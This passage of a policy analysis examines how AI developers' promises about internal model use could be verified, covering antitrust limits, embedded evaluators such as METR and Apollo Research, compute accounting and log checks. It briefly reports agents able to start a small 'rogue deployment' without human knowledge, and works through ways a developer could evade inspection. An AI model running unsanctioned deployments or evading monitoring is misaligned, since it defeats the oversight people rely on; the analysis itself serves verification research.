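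Exchanging information can be illegal too. Competition authorities distrust arrangements that let competitors watch one another closely, because cartels need to catch members who cheat. The features of such arrangements that would help two AI developers enforce a safety agreement would also help a cartel.

American courts allow some exchanges of information between competitors. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court considered whether the information was current, whether it identified particular companies, and whether the public could see it too. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors raise similar concerns about recent, company-specific and confidential information. A private message saying "our staff will start using the new model on 1 March, and we plan to release it in June" would have all three properties. Publishing the same facts is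 usually safer, though a public announcement can still be a signal to competitors. OpenAI therefore probably took less legal risk by putting its perplexity scores on its website than it would have by sending them privately to Anthropic.

Warnings about incidents should also be easier to defend under antitrust law. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. Telling other developers to check their software because agents escaped through it seems closer to sharing threat information, while the start date of a model that will shape next year's products is closer to a business plan.

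Aggregated figures reduce the legal risk but make cheating harder to detect. The American agencies' old guidelines for health care described a legally safe way for companies to exchange data on prices and wages. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each figure had to combine data from at least five companies, and no company could contribute more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees that an exchange is legally safe, but the conditions show what regulators once found acceptable.

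Suppose five developers agree to use no more than 10% of their research computing power on unreleased models. Four of them use exactly 10% and the fifth uses 30%. An intermediary publishes the average, 14%. An honest developer can subtract its own figure and work out that the other four average 15%, so it knows that someone has broken the agreement. But it can't tell whether one company is at 30% or all four are at 15%. It could respond only by punishing everyone, as the firms in Green and Porter's model do. With two developers, each could work out the other's figure from the average. The three-month delay would also exceed the two-month limit in the less favourable illustration of a self-enforcing commitment.

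A neutral intermediary could instead look at the individual figures and tell the developers only who had kept the promise. Rivals would learn much less about each other's plans, and could still respond to a company that broke it. This design seems the most promising, but it is legal only if the agreement itself is lawful. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels but didn't sell the cartels' products. A safety organisation that helped AI developers enforce an unlawful delay could also be fined.

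*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) reviews forms of cooperation that researchers had proposed for AI companies and suggests ways to reduce the antitrust risks. Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as a major obstacle to their scheme for coordinated pauses. American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and they are generally free to lobby together for a new law. A law requiring every developer to publish the dates when it started and stopped using each internal model would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

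## Checking what developers report: outside assessors and technical measurement

A developer that breaks a promise about internal use will probably leave the breach out of its own reports. To catch it, a rival needs evidence from people who don't work for the developer, or from measurements that the developer can't easily adjust. The promise "we will not use model X for AI research", where X is an unreleased model, is a good test of both kinds of evidence.

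### METR's pilot at four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR examined each company as a whole, so the timing of the assessment didn't depend on a release. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it highly robust.

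METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it as a whole. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval.

The companies still kept a lot of control. Each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned these changes only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with them, and says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

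The most serious problem for a rival is that any company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. The report names four participants, but readers would have no way to know if a fifth had joined and then withdrawn when METR asked an awkward question. A developer that had broken a promise would have the strongest reason to leave. An easy fix would be for every participant to announce at the start that it was taking part, so that readers would notice if one was missing from the final report.

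A rival could learn some general facts from the report. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, quotes several: AI wrote "a large percentage" of Anthropic's code, Google used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI had made it part of daily research and development. The agents often had permissions comparable to employees'. Any competitor would have assumed most of this already. The statements don't identify which model did the work or when it started, so they couldn't show whether a company was keeping model X out of AI research.

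METR itself was in a much better position, since it could use the unreleased models and ask how staff were using them. But it published its report on 19 May, 92 days after the assessment began and 64 days after it ended. Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview during that period, and Anthropic disclosed this six weeks before the report came out.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's *Featured Research* lists only one Frontier Risk Report up to the end of August, and the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn each cover a single company. A second joint assessment could have been under way by December with nothing yet published, since the first took two months to appear. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of whole companies are much more promising than assessments of single models at release. A rival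 would benefit most from a fixed schedule, because it could then see when a date was missed.

An outside assessor can also help by publicly disagreeing with a developer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claims about the risks of automated AI research and found that they did not adequately support the company's conclusion. It thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other collaborations, but someone who had read only the report would have found it harder to judge how much it added.

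For an earlier review, in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. This may be acceptable when the developer wants an honest second opinion, but a rival enforcing a promise is worried that the developer will try to game the review.

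### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar pledge. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

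Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, under which companies would "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report, notes that nobody had settled who would pay, how much access evaluators would get or whom they would report to. The accord is voluntary, unlike the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. OpenAI says it has committed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor could approve those controls without checking whether engineers were using a particular model for research.

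By December, Anthropic had gone furthest in giving outside assessors access. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

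METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access to Anthropic. Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

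OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models deceive or work against their developers, will send six people for four months. They will look at training, safety tests and internal use.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research group, will review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour for six weeks from early December. It will have access to at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI.
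- **METR** will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement for a separate assessment of the company's monitoring.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

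Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote.

### What an embedded evaluator could say about model X

If engineers break the promise and start using model X to write training code, an evaluator who works in the same building might hear about it within days. Whether a rival developer ever finds out depends on the disclosure terms in the evaluator's contract.

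| Assessor | What it may publish | If it found out that staff were using X for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its own findings, with narrow redactions | It could probably say so publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information | It would need independent evidence or OpenAI's formal confirmation if it had learned this from an employee |
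| Transluce at OpenAI | Results on released models only | It could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but couldn't publish results about X |

The rule on Apollo Research's conversations with OpenAI employees is important because the engineers who use a model know best what they use it for. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A rival would want to know about such a refusal but couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI was hiding a breach or protecting an unrelated secret.

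OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the pilot.

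Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* includes similar terms. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which helps readers judge the results. But it cannot publish results about internal-only models, the subject a rival cares about most. OpenAI could lift the restriction on model X by releasing it, but by then the breach might be months old.

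Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Formosa Deportiva quotes one of the two as saying that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less from frightened staff.

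The evaluators' purpose also limits what they check. Apollo Research will check whether *models* tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. If an engineer asks model X to improve a training script and it does, the model has followed instructions. Apollo could therefore correctly report that it found no subversion even if the engineer broke the promise every day.

### Who pays, and what rivals are told

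Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits, which it expected to use their own funding.

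METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens to run them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Refusing payment removes one reason to be lenient with a developer, but both groups still need the developer's permission to return. METR's account of its pilot shows that needing this permission can affect what even an unpaid assessor publishes.

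None of these arrangements, as the companies and assessors describe them, lets a rival see the findings privately. OpenAI learns what METR found at Anthropic when METR publishes it for everyone. Publication can be slow. In an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test its monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't disclose where it had done so. The researchers expected greater transparency in future.

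*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for assessors OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw, but the rival needs to hear about a broken promise while it can still respond, and the only fix is for the developer to stop. If an assessor's contract treats both the same way, a developer could stop using model X during the waiting period and keep everything it had gained.

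METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two developers made the same promise about their unreleased models, METR could perhaps serve as the kind of neutral intermediary described earlier. It would need permission from both companies to share its findings, and much wider access at OpenAI, where its first assessment covers one training run.

Developers have reason to be cautious about outside evaluators. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside evaluation, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after the evaluation has ended. The paper, which Google supported, proposes limiting each evaluator to the access a particular test requires, for only as long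 as the test requires it, rather than keeping evaluators out.

That is good security practice, but it also makes a breach easier to miss. An assessor who may examine only one model for six weeks can study it thoroughly and know nothing about X. Anthropic's arrangement with METR carries more risk of leaks but gives METR a better chance of noticing something that nobody asked it to look for.

Even with wide access, evaluators may not understand what they see. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.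 A developer that uses AI for most of its coding could produce far more records in an ordinary week than six people can read, so an inspector would need ways to decide where to look.

### What satellites and power meters show

Outsiders can learn some things about a data centre without permission. Satellite images show how large the buildings are, when construction ends and how much cooling equipment is outside. Planning documents and electricity connections often show the power supply. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index mentioned earlier, combines images with permits and other public records to estimate the size of large AI data centres.

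Dividing the power a site can draw by the power each chip uses gives an estimate of how many chips the site holds. If a site can draw 150 megawatts, and each AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the site has room for about 100,000 chips. The estimate would be too high if the owner hadn't installed all the chips yet, and too low if newer chips used less power.

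From this, a rival can learn how much computing power a developer could use, and satellites can reveal a new site long before it opens. But satellites can't show whether a chip is helping a customer write a speech or running model X for an engineer. Frequent power readings reveal more, because the demand of a large training run can rise and fall as thousands of chips work and pause together, but they still don't identify the model.

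Satellite images and power data would therefore provide no evidence that a developer had broken the promise about model X. They would help with a different agreement, such as one limiting the size of each developer's data centres. They can also give an inspector an independent figure for the total number of chips, which is useful for the accounting method described below.

### Workload classification

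Someone with access to a data centre can try to work out, without reading the data, what kind of job the chips are doing, which is called workload classification. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help regulators this way.

An inspector would record each chip's processing load, memory use, power draw and data exchange with other chips. Software would then compare these patterns with those of known jobs. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically repeat the same step for weeks and exchange large amounts of data at the end of each one. A model that answers requests usually runs on much smaller groups of chips, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

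Live measurements could help enforce a promise not to train a new model before June. A training run that should have stopped would be visible to an inspector within hours or days, though the inspector might mistake it for another large scientific calculation.

The promise about model X is much harder to check. When an engineer asks X to write training code, the chips process a request as they would for any customer. If the engineer then uses that code in an experiment, the chips train a model as they would with code written entirely by a person. Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from answering requests would miss the breach, because both jobs fall into permitted categories.

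Classification might reveal a sudden increase in the number of chips answering requests from internal users, if the inspector also knew who was sending the requests. That would be a reason to ask questions, but the increase could equally come from routine work, such as the sales department starting to use AI to prepare presentations.

### Compute accounting

An inspector can also check whether a developer's declared work explains how much computing its chips have done. The check has three steps:

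1. Count the chips and the hours they ran, and estimate how many operations they performed.
2. Add up the operations that the declared jobs should have needed. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and generating text takes roughly two per parameter for each token.
3. Compare the two totals. A large unexplained remainder may mean that the developer has left something out.

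Suppose each of the 100,000 chips in the example above can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of this during training. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply, would occupy the whole site for 29 days. If the developer tried to hide the run by using only 10% of the site's capacity, it would take about 290 days. An inspector whose accounts were accurate to within 10% would have a reasonable chance of catching a secret run of this size before it ended, and a very good chance if the developer used more of the site to finish sooner.

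Using model X takes far less computing power. Suppose X uses 500 billion parameters for each token, so generating a token takes 10^12 operations. Suppose also that a thousand researchers each generate 50 million tokens a day with it. Chips usually run at a smaller fraction of their maximum speed when they generate text, so assume 10%. The researchers then need about 5,800 chips, or 5.8% of the site, which is within the 10% margin of error. If only 50 researchers use X, they need about 290 chips, or 0.3%.

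Compute accounting also can't detect a breach if the developer reports its computing accurately but misstates the purpose. The developer might report that 5,800 chips were running X for "internal software work". The totals would match, and the inspector would have no reason to investigate. For this promise, accounting is mainly useful for checking that the developer hasn't left a large number of machines out of its other records.

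Developers may not want to share even this much. Anthropic said publicly in October that information about the computing and training behind its models can be commercially sensitive, according to Infobae. An inspector could see the figures and keep them confidential, but a rival could check the arithmetic itself only if the developer agreed to reveal roughly how large its models are.

### Checking the records of what models were asked

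The most direct evidence would be a log that records each request, the answer, and which model produced it. Many companies already keep similar records for security or billing, but it is hard to know whether a log is accurate and complete.

When the developer creates a log entry, it can give the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of that entry, which makes the log harder to change later. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the entry's contents, but it will no longer match if anyone alters them. The inspector later picks some entries at random, asks the developer to reveal them, and reruns each request on the model named in the log. If the log lists an older model but X wrote the answer, the new answer should differ from the logged one.

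This is harder than it sounds, because the same model can give slightly different results on different chips. Small rounding differences may eventually change a word, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Two experiments from 2025 show that inspectors can allow for these differences.

*TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, describes a method in which a model's operator saves a compact record of some of the model's intermediate calculations. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. For a small Llama model, that is about a thousandth of the space needed to save the intermediate results directly. An inspector repeats the calculations and checks whether the results are close enough to the record. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

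*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's answers to check which model produced them. A model normally picks each token partly at random, but an inspector can reproduce its choices by starting from the same random number. An honest answer should then match almost token for token. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a compressed version with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the compressed model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. It differs from the error rate in practice, which depends on how much suspicion it takes to raise an alarm.

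The results are impressive, and telling X from an older model should usually be easier than telling a model from its compressed copy. But both experiments test only whether one can identify which model wrote an answer, and to enforce the promise, an inspector also has to know what the answer was for.

Suppose a developer's staff send a million requests to X each day, and 1,000 of them are for AI research. If an inspector could recognise these requests by reading them, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. If staff broke a promise every day, a week of such checks would probably reveal it.

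Reading 3,000 requests a day is a lot of work, so the inspector might use software to pick out the suspicious ones. If the software finds 90% of the requests for AI research and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 900 real cases and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flags will be correct. If the developer were keeping its promise, the software would still flag about 10,000 requests. A rival that saw only the totals would have trouble telling a cheater's 10,890 flags from an honest developer's 10,000, much like the firms in Green and Porter's model. Because the totals are so close, someone has to read at least some of the requests.

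Someone who read 100 of the dishonest developer's flagged requests would expect to find about eight real cases. Some would be obvious, such as a request to redesign the training process for X's successor. Others would look like ordinary programming. An engineer might ask X to make a data-loading program run faster without mentioning that the program feeds a training run. Or staff might use X to write software for a customer product that researchers later find useful. Even perfect records wouldn't settle whether such cases count as AI research.

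The requests would also reveal many of the developer's research ideas, so it would be especially reluctant to let an outsider read them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic methods and special hardware as possible solutions to a similar problem, in which model owners want to protect their models and evaluators want to protect their tests. In the case of X, a sealed computer that both sides had inspected could search the log and release only the few requests that a person needed to read. This could keep the search terms secret from the developer and the rest of the log secret from the evaluator.

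The inspector can't find a request in the logs if the developer never recorded it, but the total number of chips limits how much unrecorded work could have taken place. In the example above, accounts with a 10% margin of error would leave room for a thousand researchers to use X off the record. To rule out even a group of 50, the margin would have to be below 0.3%, which seems very demanding for a site with 100,000 chips that break down, sit idle and constantly switch between jobs.

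Researchers have proposed more secure ways to collect these measurements, but most are at an early stage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They think governments could eventually combine several of these so that one failure wouldn't ruin the whole system. They also warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

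### How soon a rival would know

An embedded evaluator could make up for some of the weaknesses of the technical methods. The evaluator could ask an engineer about a suspicious request found in a log check, or search the log for entries that match something an engineer mentioned in conversation. Combining the two would work best at a company that let the evaluator talk to anyone and didn't need to confirm each conversation before publication.

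Suppose the inspector checks a sample every week and takes another week to read the suspicious requests and interview staff. The inspector would then find an obvious breach within about two weeks. If the inspector took another 72 days to publish the finding, as METR and Redwood did with the summary of their work at OpenAI, the rival would learn of the breach after about 86 days. That is within the six-month limit in the first illustration of a self-enforcing commitment but beyond the two-month limit in the second.

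Most of that delay would come after the inspector knew the result, so faster computers or better statistical tests would do little to shorten it. The developers could cut it to about three weeks by agreeing that the inspector must tell the other party within seven days whether it has found a breach, and must disclose nothing else about the model.
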